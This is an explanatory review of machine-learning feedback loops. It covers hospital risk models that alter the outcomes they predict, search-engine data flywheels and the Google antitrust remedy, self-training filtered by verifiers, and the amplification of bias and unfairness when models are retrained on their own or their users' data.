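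A falling AUC is no more reliable as a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change means when doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model now divides patients into two groups:

| Who got treatment before | Who gets it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
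| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The top row covers a common case, a new preventive treatment for people at high risk. If the treatment works, these people do better than the model predicted and become harder to tell apart from everyone else, so the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model in response would lose a tool that helped its patients.

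By contrast, checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would catch the change in the example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and the hospital saw 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and remains calibrated after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the treatment made no difference to those affected. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be evidence that a model is having an effect, good or bad. Retraining removes this evidence, because the next version would predict 20% survival, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would remain accurate.

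These results cover a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a uniform treatment policy before the model is used. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in numerical experiments without assuming extreme treatment effects, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The results don't show that any particular hospital has done this, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

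### When a warning prevents the death it predicts

A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts, which makes it look wrong in the data. Suppose that a model flags 100 hospital patients, of whom 40 would die without extra care. Doctors respond to the flags and save 30 of them, so 10 die. The model now seems to have raised 90 false alarms, although 30 of those patients survived because of the flags. The next version trains on records in which only 10% of patients with these signs died. If 10% is about average for the ward, the new version learns that the signs don't indicate extra risk.

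If the new version stops flagging these patients and they no longer get extra care, 40 of the next 100 die. A version trained on those deaths would flag them again. This is the same alternating pattern as in the navigation app, with more deaths in every other round. Keeping the old records slows the process but does not prevent it. Suppose the file begins with 100 untreated patients and 40 deaths, and the hospital flags anyone whose estimated risk is at least 20%. The estimated risk falls to 25% after the first round with the model, 20% after the second and 17.5% after the third. In the fourth round the flags stop and 40 patients die, which raises the estimate to 22%.

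*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), contrasts two kinds of real hospital model. A prediction of readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, whereas a high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. In both cases, the patient's recorded signs stay the same but the outcome associated with them changes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, likewise warn that a new risk score becomes miscalibrated when an existing score was already influencing the treatment recorded in its data.

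### Simulations with hospital records

The largest study of self-defeating loops in hospitals, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), is a simulation using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), explains the procedure. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For a set share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the record from "died" to "survived", as if doctors had acted in time. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

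After each update, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. In the published results, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39%. In one example in the preprint, based on the Boston data, doctors prevented only one in twenty of the correctly predicted deaths. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors, and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after another round or two of retraining.

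Part of the 39% loss could come from neglect instead of successful treatment, because the main simulations included both. For 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, they changed the outcome from "survived" to "died". In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients die, saving one in twenty of the predicted deaths changes four or five labels. With a specificity of 0.44, the neglect rule changes about four more, and these are deaths among patients who looked safe. To include them and keep catching 90% of deaths, a model may have to lower its threshold a long way. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also damaged models when the simulations assumed little or no neglect. Averaged over all the rounds, specificity fell by 20%, from 0.60 to 0.48.

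A hospital can have this problem even if it leaves its first model unchanged. In another simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and preventing the injury also prevented some later deaths. Vaid and colleagues then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. Its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been with unaffected data. In a third simulation, doctors used two models at once, and acting on one model's prediction made the other's out of date.

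Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated self-fulfilling predictions with data from 31,269 intensive-care patients. If the simulated doctors believed a wrong prediction that a patient would die, they switched to palliative care and the patient's label became "died". When doctors always trusted the model, the false alarm rate began at 20% and kept rising over some 50 updates. It rose much more slowly when doctors were more sceptical. The AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order and only the cut-off had shifted.

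Adam and colleagues could see the false alarms only because their test patients kept their original labels. In a real hospital, the wrongly flagged patients would have died, and the mistakes would have looked like correct predictions. The simulation assumes that every patient whom the doctors wrongly give up on dies, an extreme assumption that Vaid and colleagues criticise as unrealistic.

Deciding whether to update a model is still difficult. Adam and colleagues retrained one model every year on records from 1996 to 2019 and never updated another. The retrained model did much better without feedback, because medicine and record-keeping had changed, but the other model did better with feedback. Retraining on only the latest year helps a model adapt quickly, but with feedback it was among the worst options because it discarded the older, unaffected records.

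### Evidence from a working hospital

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn when patients on its medical wards are getting worse. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed the clinicians and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with further medical action, so the alerts probably influenced care, though clinicians may also have agreed most readily with alerts about patients they would have treated anyway.

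The researchers then used these observations to simulate retraining. In the setting closest to the real hospital, they assumed that about 10% of alerts led to an effective intervention. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over successive rounds. In Vaid and colleagues' Boston example, the AUC fell by almost 10% after a single retraining, even with half that rate of effective intervention. The models and patients differ, but the Toronto figures suggest that one careful update need not ruin a model's performance. These figures are partly simulated because the study measured how clinicians responded to live alerts, not how a retrained model performed in use.

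Colacci and colleagues also found that removing patients who had an alert but did not get worse may help, since the alert might have saved them. This filter removes too many people. In the example of 100 flagged patients, it would remove the 30 whom doctors saved and the 60 who would have lived anyway, leaving only the 10 who died. A model trained on those 10 without older records would treat the warning signs as always fatal.

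### Fairness measures after deployment

Predictions that change outcomes also change many measures of group disparity. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove that a model's error rates and predictive values can shift after deployment even if the population stays the same. A predictive value is the share of positive (or negative) predictions that turn out to be correct. Demographic parity, which requires the model to give each group positive predictions at the same rate, doesn't shift this way because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

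In one example, a simulated lender uses a model to predict which applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. The lender at first approves 30% of low-income applicants in each of two groups, so about 45% of them become homeowners. The model predicts that no low-income applicant will, so it is right about 55% of the time in both groups. The lender then approves more low-income applicants in the poorer group. If it approves 90% of them, the model's negative predictions for that group are right only about 24% of the time, while the other group's figure stays at 55%. By this measure, the model has become unfair because more people in the poorer group now own homes.

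Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions changed could do real damage. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 in each would die without extra care. Staff save 30 people in group A but none in group B, whose ward is short of nurses. The model now seems to overestimate the risk for group A, although its predictions of the need for care were equally accurate for both groups. A retrained model that can tell the groups apart would lower group A's scores, and those patients could lose the care that was keeping them alive. Adding a fairness rule at each retraining is not a dependable safeguard, as Xie and Zhang (2024) found in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, using a model where applicants adapt to the system that judges them.

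Mishler and Dalmasso propose judging predictions against what would have happened without the intervention. In the hospital example, this is 40 deaths in each group, whatever the staff do. A model trained to predict this outcome would therefore not need retraining just because doctors had acted on its warnings. But nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. As with the detained defendants, a hospital can estimate this only if its records cover the reasons for treatment and some similar patients go untreated.

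## When does deployment improve the data, and for whom?

The hospital models in the last section could make their own data worse by helping to save patients. In many consumer products, use improves the data instead. When a search engine returns good results, more people use it, their clicks show which results were useful, and engineers use those clicks to improve later results. Businesses often call this reinforcing loop a data flywheel.

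The loop can be weak even if every link works. Suppose a search engine gains 10% more users and so 10% more data. The extra data improve its results by 1%, which attracts another 0.5% of users. The next turn adds only 0.025%, and the total gain in users levels off at about 10.5%. The loop would keep growing without outside help only if each turn brought in at least as many users as the one before.

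### How much does extra data improve search results?

Google has more data than its rivals and may also have better algorithms, so comparing its results with theirs can't show which matters more. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of data with the help of Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only how much data from past searches it used. More data improved the results substantially for rare queries but hardly at all for popular ones.

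Human assessors also compared results from Cliqz and Google without knowing which engine had produced them. The two engines' results were similar in quality for popular queries. For rare queries, Google's results were only slightly worse than usual, while Cliqz's were much worse. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the study.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal records from Microsoft's search engine Bing to follow new queries as more people typed them. The click-through rate, which is how often people click on the results, rose with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches. Going from 10 searches to 100 therefore helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes 100 times as many additional searches, so extra data help most for rare queries.

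By the same rule, Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The estimate extrapolates from new queries to established ones, and they call it more speculative than their other findings. A trial in China suggests an effect of similar size. Klein and colleagues report that a smaller search engine there lost 4.6% of its clicks on search suggestions when researchers cut off the data it was getting from the market leader.

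The German and American results are compatible. Cliqz had very little data, so adding more helped a lot, whereas Bing already sees many of the queries that matter. The average gain can also be modest even when people who ask unusual questions benefit greatly.

### Do better results bring more users?

Allcott and colleagues tested this link too, in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page for some of these users. Those who saw the reversed order rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's market share in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about nine points.

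Unfamiliarity with Bing mattered more, and people can't respond to improvements in a product they have never tried. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Of those who were paid to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it, and two thirds of these said it was better than they had expected.

Because both links are this weak, the feedback loop adds little. In the researchers' simulations, it made other changes in market share only about 1% larger. Forcing Google to share its data with Bing left Google with 88.9% of the desktop market. Removing every obstacle on the users' side, including their mistaken beliefs about quality, raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

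These figures exclude advertising and phones, where changing the search engine is harder. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google.

### User data in *United States v. Google*

A US federal court attributed a much larger role to user data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown alongside search results, mainly through contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. In its ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a positive feedback loop in which data improve the results, better results attract users and then advertisers, and the advertising revenue pays for more users.

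According to the court's evidence, Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined. One of its ranking models used 13 months of clicks and queries, an amount that would have taken Bing more than 17 years to collect. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The court accepted that additional data help less after some point, but found it far from established where that point is and said that data keep some value even beyond it. It concluded that smaller engines were stuck in place or caught in a "downward spiral of scale and revenue".

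Most of this evidence concerns how much data Google had and how it used it. The court did not calculate how much the extra data improved the results, and it rejected Google's argument that the court had to work out what share of the advantage came from the illegal contracts.

Its loop also differs from the one Allcott and colleagues measured, because it includes money. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers, and about half of all US queries came through the defaults covered by its contracts. A company that can buy the default position keeps receiving data even if few users notice how good its results are. So the wider commercial loop can be strong even if clicks have little direct effect on quality and, through quality, on market share.

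The remedy in *United States v. Google* is meant to break the loop by making Google share data. Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some user interaction data at marginal cost, but not its advertising data, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. Klein and colleagues think data sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not enough. Allcott and colleagues expect it to change little unless people also get to try other search engines.

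Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice defends the data-sharing order and asks for a ban on Google's payments for default positions, which the judge had refused to impose. When the department filed that brief on 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

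### Retraining on what users accept

AI products can learn from a more direct signal than a click on a search result. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL*, a company post from September 2025, describes how Cursor retrained the Tab model on those choices using reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In the post's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

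Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted interruptions. That is useful, but it does not show that the accepted code was better, since people can accept code that contains a mistake. A later section covers other problems with training on approval.

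### Data that a model makes and a check filters

A model can also generate its own training data if something else decides which of its attempts are correct. The check may be unit tests for code, a proof checker, or the rules that determine who won a game. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count systems that rely on outside verifiers as self-improving, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

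Training a model on everything it writes would, on average, leave its behavior unchanged. The check adds information about which attempts were right. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in four, picking out a correct attempt provides log₂(4), or 2 bits, of information, because it narrows the possibilities to a quarter of what the model might have written. The method works best on problems that the model solves occasionally, because the check adds no information when the model is always right and leaves nothing to train on when it never succeeds.

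Games are the clearest case because the rules determine the winner without error. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games it played against itself, starting from random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a less exact check. A language model wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the researchers kept the reasoning only if it led to the known answer. They trained the model on the reasoning they kept and repeated the process. Its accuracy reached 68.8%, compared with 36.6% when they only showed it a few worked examples and 60% when they trained it on the answers without any reasoning. But each question had five options, so a model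 guessing at random would pass one time in five, and some of the reasoning it learned from would be nonsense.

How accurate a check must be depends on how often the model's attempts are correct. The check in the table below accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct share of accepted data if 5% of wrong attempts pass | Most wrong attempts that may pass if 90% of accepted data are to be correct |
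|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 11% |
| 20% | 83% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 29% | 0.23% |

With a 2% success rate, 1,000 attempts contain 20 correct ones and 980 wrong ones. A check that passes 5% of the wrong attempts lets through 49 errors, more than the number of correct attempts. The check has to be stricter for harder problems, which are where developers most want new data.

Even the 29% in the last row is much better than 2%, so an imperfect check can still help. Repeated errors of the same kind are more dangerous than scattered ones. If a set of unit tests never includes a negative number, code that fails on negative numbers passes every time, and each generation of the model learns to write more of it and less of the code that the tests reject. A check that rejects unusual but correct solutions likewise gradually removes them from the data.

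A second model can also do the filtering, though its judgement does not prove correctness. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of their educational value. Training on these pages instead of unfiltered ones improved scores on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by 12% and 24%. Most of the information was already on the web, so the filter only had to select it. Generated text with no check is a different case, which a later section covers.

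### When a group of users leaves

A unit test gives the same verdict whoever asked for the code. A product that learns from its users has no such fixed standard, since it learns from whoever is still using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show how the flywheel can then work for most users and against a minority. In their model, each group's size changes from one round to the next by this rule:

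next round's users = current users × retention rate + newcomers

A group's retention rate is the share of its users who stay, and it falls as the model's error for that group rises. If retention is constant, the group's size stops changing when as many users join as leave, which happens when its size equals newcomers / (1 − retention).

Suppose two groups each gain 50 new users per round, with retention of 0.95 and 0.80. The first settles at 1,000 users (50/0.05) and the second at 250 (50/0.20). Although equal numbers of people try the product, the second group supplies only a fifth of the data. If the next version gives this group less weight and its retention falls to 0.70, the group shrinks to about 167 users, or 14% of the total.

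The company's own figures may look better as this happens. Suppose the two groups' error rates are 5% and 20%, the same as the shares of each group who leave. The average error falls from 12.5% when the groups are equal in size to 8% once they settle at 1,000 and 250, although the model hasn't improved for anyone.

Even groups that start out the same size can become unequal. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a model must predict a single number for everyone, when the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. Predicting 0 gives both groups the same error. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction that minimises average error moves towards that group's answer, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. Under the example's rule for how error affects retention, an imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first, and the model ends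 up serving only one group. If users had been less sensitive to errors, the groups could have returned to equal size.

### Training for the worst-served users

Standard training minimises the average error over all users, which gives a large group more influence than a small one. Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the error of whichever group is worst off. Since products like speech recognisers often don't record which group a user belongs to, their method trains the model for the least favourable reweighting of the data within a limit. Developers have to set this limit by choosing the size of the smallest group they want to protect.

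In practice, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 contributes 0, one with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1, which is 25 times as much as the second. If the model does badly on a group, the group's members will tend to be above the threshold, even though nobody has labelled them as members.

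The researchers first tried this on two simulated groups of equal size that one classifier could serve well. Under standard training, one group's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds, but under the new method it stayed at about 80%.

They then built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in different proportions. Online workers used one of the systems to retype tweets in one of the two varieties, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. For African-American English, the new method raised the median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. If people behaved as they said they would, the higher retention would eventually double the number of users in the African-American English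 group, because 1/(1 − 0.85) is twice 1/(1 − 0.70).

However, the researchers measured retention with a yes-or-no survey question after one short task and simulated the later rounds, so they never observed anyone leaving a product. The workers also copied tweets assigned to them, so they may not have spoken the variety they were typing.

The method also gives extra weight to spam and wrongly labelled examples, because they have high losses too, and an attacker could exploit this by adding bad data. The people with the highest losses may not belong to the group that has suffered discrimination, so Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The method can't recover a group that has disappeared from the data altogether.

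### Have speakers with unfamiliar accents left?

Speech recognition is the standard real-world example of this loop, and part of the loop is well documented. Pagan and colleagues cite evidence that Amazon's Alexa and Google Home worked much better for native speakers than for non-native speakers. They point out that if non-native speakers stopped using a device, the company might not notice, because its new recordings would come from the people who kept using it.

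The departure of badly served users is an assumption in both papers. Pagan and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, and Hashimoto and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility in any system retrained on its users' data. The search experiment gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since reversing Bing's results drove away few users, if any. But a badly ordered page still contains the right link, whereas a voice assistant that misunderstands every request is useless. A company could test the assumption by improving speech recognition for a random half of the speakers it serves badly and comparing how many people in each half still use the product a few months later.

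## Does a bias grow when models are retrained on their own labels?

People who use a product can pass its mistakes on to the next version. Suppose a photo site suggests tags. Some people accept the suggestions, others type their own, and developers later collect the tagged photos from the web to train the next tagging model. The photos are real, but many of the labels came from a model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed what happens to a bias in model-labelled data like this. They mention an early case at Google, where researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they worried that the system would be trained on its own translations from the web.

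Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. People label m new examples.
2. The current model labels k more.
3. Developers add both sets to all the data collected so far and train a new model on the total.

Only the labels change from round to round. The examples always come from the same source, since a tagging model probably has little influence on which photos people take. New human labels follow the same pattern as the original ones. Taori and Hashimoto measure bias amplification against those original human labels instead of the latest training set, so their figure includes all the bias the loop has added so far.

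### Nurses and doctors

Their toy example is a set of photos of women who work in health care. Twice as many are labelled "nurse" as "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which label is right. Suppose there are 300 photos, 200 of them labelled "nurse", and each round adds 30 human labels and 120 model labels.

A model that always picks the more likely label will label all 120 new women as nurses. People label another 20 as nurses and 10 as doctors. The dataset now has 340 nurses among 450 photos, so their share has risen from 66.7% to 75.6%. Every later round also adds 140 nurses and 10 doctors, so the share reaches 90% after 14 rounds in total and gradually approaches 93.3%.

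If the model instead samples its labels in proportion to the training data, it labels a random two thirds of the 120 women as nurses, or 80. People label another 20 as nurses, so 100 of the 150 new labels are "nurse" and the dataset stays at 66.7% nurses.

The table shows where the share of nurses ends up with other mixtures of human and model labels.

| New labels that come from people | Model picks the likelier label | Model samples in proportion |
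|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| None | 100% | 66.7% on average |

In the last row, sampling keeps the share steady only on average. Without human labels to correct it, the share in an individual run would drift and settle at a random level, as the patrols do in the urn model when two districts have equal crime.

When the model picks the more likely label, the size of the original majority makes little difference. With the same mixture of labels, the share of women labelled as nurses would climb towards 90% even if it had started at only 51%.

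Sampling makes more of the labels wrong. If the original labels are accurate, always answering "nurse" is right for 67% of the women, while sampling is right for only 56%. A developer who chooses the more accurate model will therefore choose the one that distorts the dataset.

### How far can the bias grow?

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit that depends on how faithfully each model reproduces its training data. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias of the data it was trained on. If training always keeps within δ, the bias of the model's predictions never moves further from the human labels than

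(m + k)/m × δ

With 30 human and 120 model labels per round, the multiplier is 5. If training adds at most δ = 2 percentage points of bias each round, the limit is 5 × 2 = 10 points. At that limit, the model's labels are 10 points too high and the human labels are correct, so a new batch is 8 points too high on average. Training on data that is 8 points too high adds at most 2 more, so the bias doesn't grow past 10.

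The bias approaches this limit slowly because the old data dilute the new. With the same mixture of labels, the bias can reach at most about 2.5δ, half the eventual limit, by the time the dataset has grown tenfold.

The theorem requires δ to hold for any labelling of the same kind of examples and not to increase as the dataset grows. Its limit applies to averages, so a single run can exceed it by chance. Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model alone, which may understate δ.

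The theorem gives no useful limit in several situations. If people add no new labels, m is zero and there is no limit. If δ is large, the limit can be too high to reach. For the model that calls everyone a nurse, δ is at least 33 points, which would allow a share of nurses well above 100%. The theorem also treats the human labels as correct, so it sets no limit on mistakes that the model copies from people.

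Sampling is one way to keep δ small. Another relies on a conjecture called distributional generalization. When a neural network has fitted its training labels almost perfectly, its answers for examples it can't distinguish seem to follow the same proportions as the training data. Such a network would label about two thirds of the women as nurses, even though it always gives its top answer. It behaves roughly as if it copied the label of a similar training photo.

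### Tests with images and text

The researchers first tried the loop on CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They made half the pictures dogs, nine times as many as any other class, and ran 90 rounds in which the dataset grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000. The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the models had more data.

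The bias fell in some variations of this experiment. When people supplied half of the new labels, and Taori and Hashimoto either started with only 20,000 pictures or trained the model too briefly, the share of dogs moved back towards 50%. They suggest that δ shrank as the dataset grew, which outweighed the effect of the loop. When they trained every model on a random 50,000 pictures from the growing collection, to remove the benefit of extra data, the bias grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit.

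Their second experiment used imSitu, a set of photos of people doing things like cooking and jumping. In activities where human labels were between 60% and 80% female, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 97% with mostly model labels and 95% with an even mixture. In activities that the human labels associated with men, the predictions fell to less than 10% female.

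Most of this bias came from the initial training, which added 20 of the final 27 points in the first case. Retraining added the other 7. Retraining still seriously affected men, who were already underrepresented. The initial training had cut their share of predictions from 30% to 10%, and retraining cut it to 3%. The theoretical limit was also useless here because, with a δ of 20 points, it allowed 170% of the predictions to be female.

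The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences from the web. In each round, the researchers trained the original GPT-2 again on a mixture of human endings and endings written by the previous version. The model wrote 80% of the new endings. One set of models used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more probable ones. Another used beam search, which looks for the most probable ending.

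After 13 rounds of beam search, the average number of quotation marks per ending had risen from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit. With nucleus sampling it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of endings with toxic language stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search, compared with 23% in the human text. Beam search therefore also amplified the model's existing tendency to be less toxic than the human text.

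Taori and Hashimoto then trained the beam-search models for five times as long, so that they would fit the training text much more closely and behave more like samplers. The final number of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But these models were much worse at predicting new text, and 25% of the sequences of five word pieces they generated also appeared in their training data, up from 11%. The result supports the explanation for the loop, but it is weaker evidence for overfitting as a remedy.

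### Chains of models with few or no human labels

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied a harsher case in which each classifier learned only from the previous classifier's labels. Two of their datasets contained coloured digits, where the colours stood for social groups and the task was to tell whether a digit was below five. Accuracy on these fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder dataset, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as did the gap between their error rates.

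With FairFace, a collection of portraits chosen for its balance of race and gender, accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance within ten generations. But accuracy started at only 57%, so the drop was small.

A developer could easily have missed the decline. When tested against the previous classifier's labels, each new classifier was nearly 100% accurate and had almost the same error rates across groups. The problem appeared only when the researchers tested the classifiers on the original labels.

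In a second set of experiments, a chain of image generators also supplied the pictures, so the classifiers were also affected by model collapse, which the next section covers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the group the researchers treated as the minority eventually disappeared from the generated images, and the classifiers lost 15% of their accuracy. The abstract reports lost minority representation "even in initially unbiased datasets", but the group that disappeared was in CelebA. FairFace images deteriorated badly without the same change in their balance of classes and groups.

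Real data slowed the damage, and classifiers performed much better when half of their training data came from the original dataset than when all of it came from model outputs. This is consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which is twice δ for an even mixture and doesn't exist without human labels. The comparison is rough, though, because Wyllie and colleagues chose the real examples to match the previous classifier's predictions, as if badly served users had left.

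### Choosing balanced training batches

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy called STAR (stratified algorithmic reparation). It chooses the examples in each training batch so that every combination of group and label appears equally often, as far as the data allow. A classifier estimates each example's group, and the previous model in the chain usually supplies the label.

Suppose a batch needs 100 examples, with a quota of 25 for each of the four combinations of two groups and two labels. STAR draws 125 candidates, of which 60, 30, 25 and 10 belong to the four combinations. It takes 25 from each of the first three and all 10 from the last, then fills the other 15 places at random from the leftovers. The final batch would have about 38, 27, 25 and 10. The smallest combination rises only from 8% of the candidates to 10% of the batch, but the next model learns from this slightly more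 balanced batch and then labels the candidates for the model after it.

In the classifier chains, STAR reduced differences between groups for both sets of digits and for CelebA. It did not make FairFace results fairer, because the first image generator had not produced adequate pictures of six of the seven racial groups. In one set of digits, the groups' rates of favourable predictions kept converging, but the gap between their error rates began to widen after generation 15. When the generators also formed a chain, balancing their batches usually worked better than balancing the classifiers' batches, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

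STAR changes the proportions of the data without correcting any labels. If the previous model mislabelled a female doctor as a nurse, her photo counts towards the quota for nurses. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that choosing the same minority examples more often can expose them to more mislabelling. They used equal quotas for convenience and do not claim that an equal mixture is right for every task.

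*Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested what happens when bad labels depend on a model's current predictions. An image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with altered labels for half of the examples in one class. Each new label was the wrong class that the model currently rated most probable, so the labels contradicted its correct predictions and repeated its mistakes. Accuracy on that class fell overall, though it varied a lot between runs, while the training loss rose briefly and then declined. This rule is more hostile than ordinary self-labelling, which would keep the correct predictions, but it shows that a smoothly falling training loss is no evidence that a model is learning the right labels.

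### Does generated data always amplify bias?

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, found mixed results for image classifiers. They kept the original pictures, added generated ones from up to three recent rounds, and filtered out poor images. They trained several kinds of classifier over up to ten generations.

With coloured digits, most measures of bias barely changed or improved slightly, even when the colours were unevenly distributed at the start. VGG-19, a large classifier, improved on the worst-served subgroups when the starting data were balanced and got worse on them when the data were unbalanced, while the smaller AlexNet did the reverse.

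On CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broader classes, two measures of the gaps between subgroups improved for every classifier trained from scratch, but some of these classifiers became less accurate, by up to 20% for the smallest one. A gap can shrink because results get worse for the best-served subgroup, so a smaller gap is not necessarily a benefit. Classifiers already trained on another large image collection deteriorated faster, in both accuracy and several measures of bias.

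On photos where the background often indicates what the object is, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background over four generations. The generated data seem to have weakened this bias, though many of the models also lost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that each generation multiplies the bias by (1 − γ)(1 + d), where γ is the proportion of the bias that the model's design removes and d is the proportion that flaws in the data add. If the design removes 20% and the data add 30%, the factor is 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, and the bias grows. If the data add only 20%, the factor is 0.96 and the bias shrinks. The formula is a conjecture, and its terms are hard to measure. It also implies that an unbiased model stays unbiased, which would be false if the training method introduced its own error.

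Experiments with newer language models also gave mixed results. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, then repeatedly trained models on text written by their predecessors. Another model scored the strength of each trait out of 100. The trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. It usually stayed about the same or faded, and when it grew, the text generally became less coherent.

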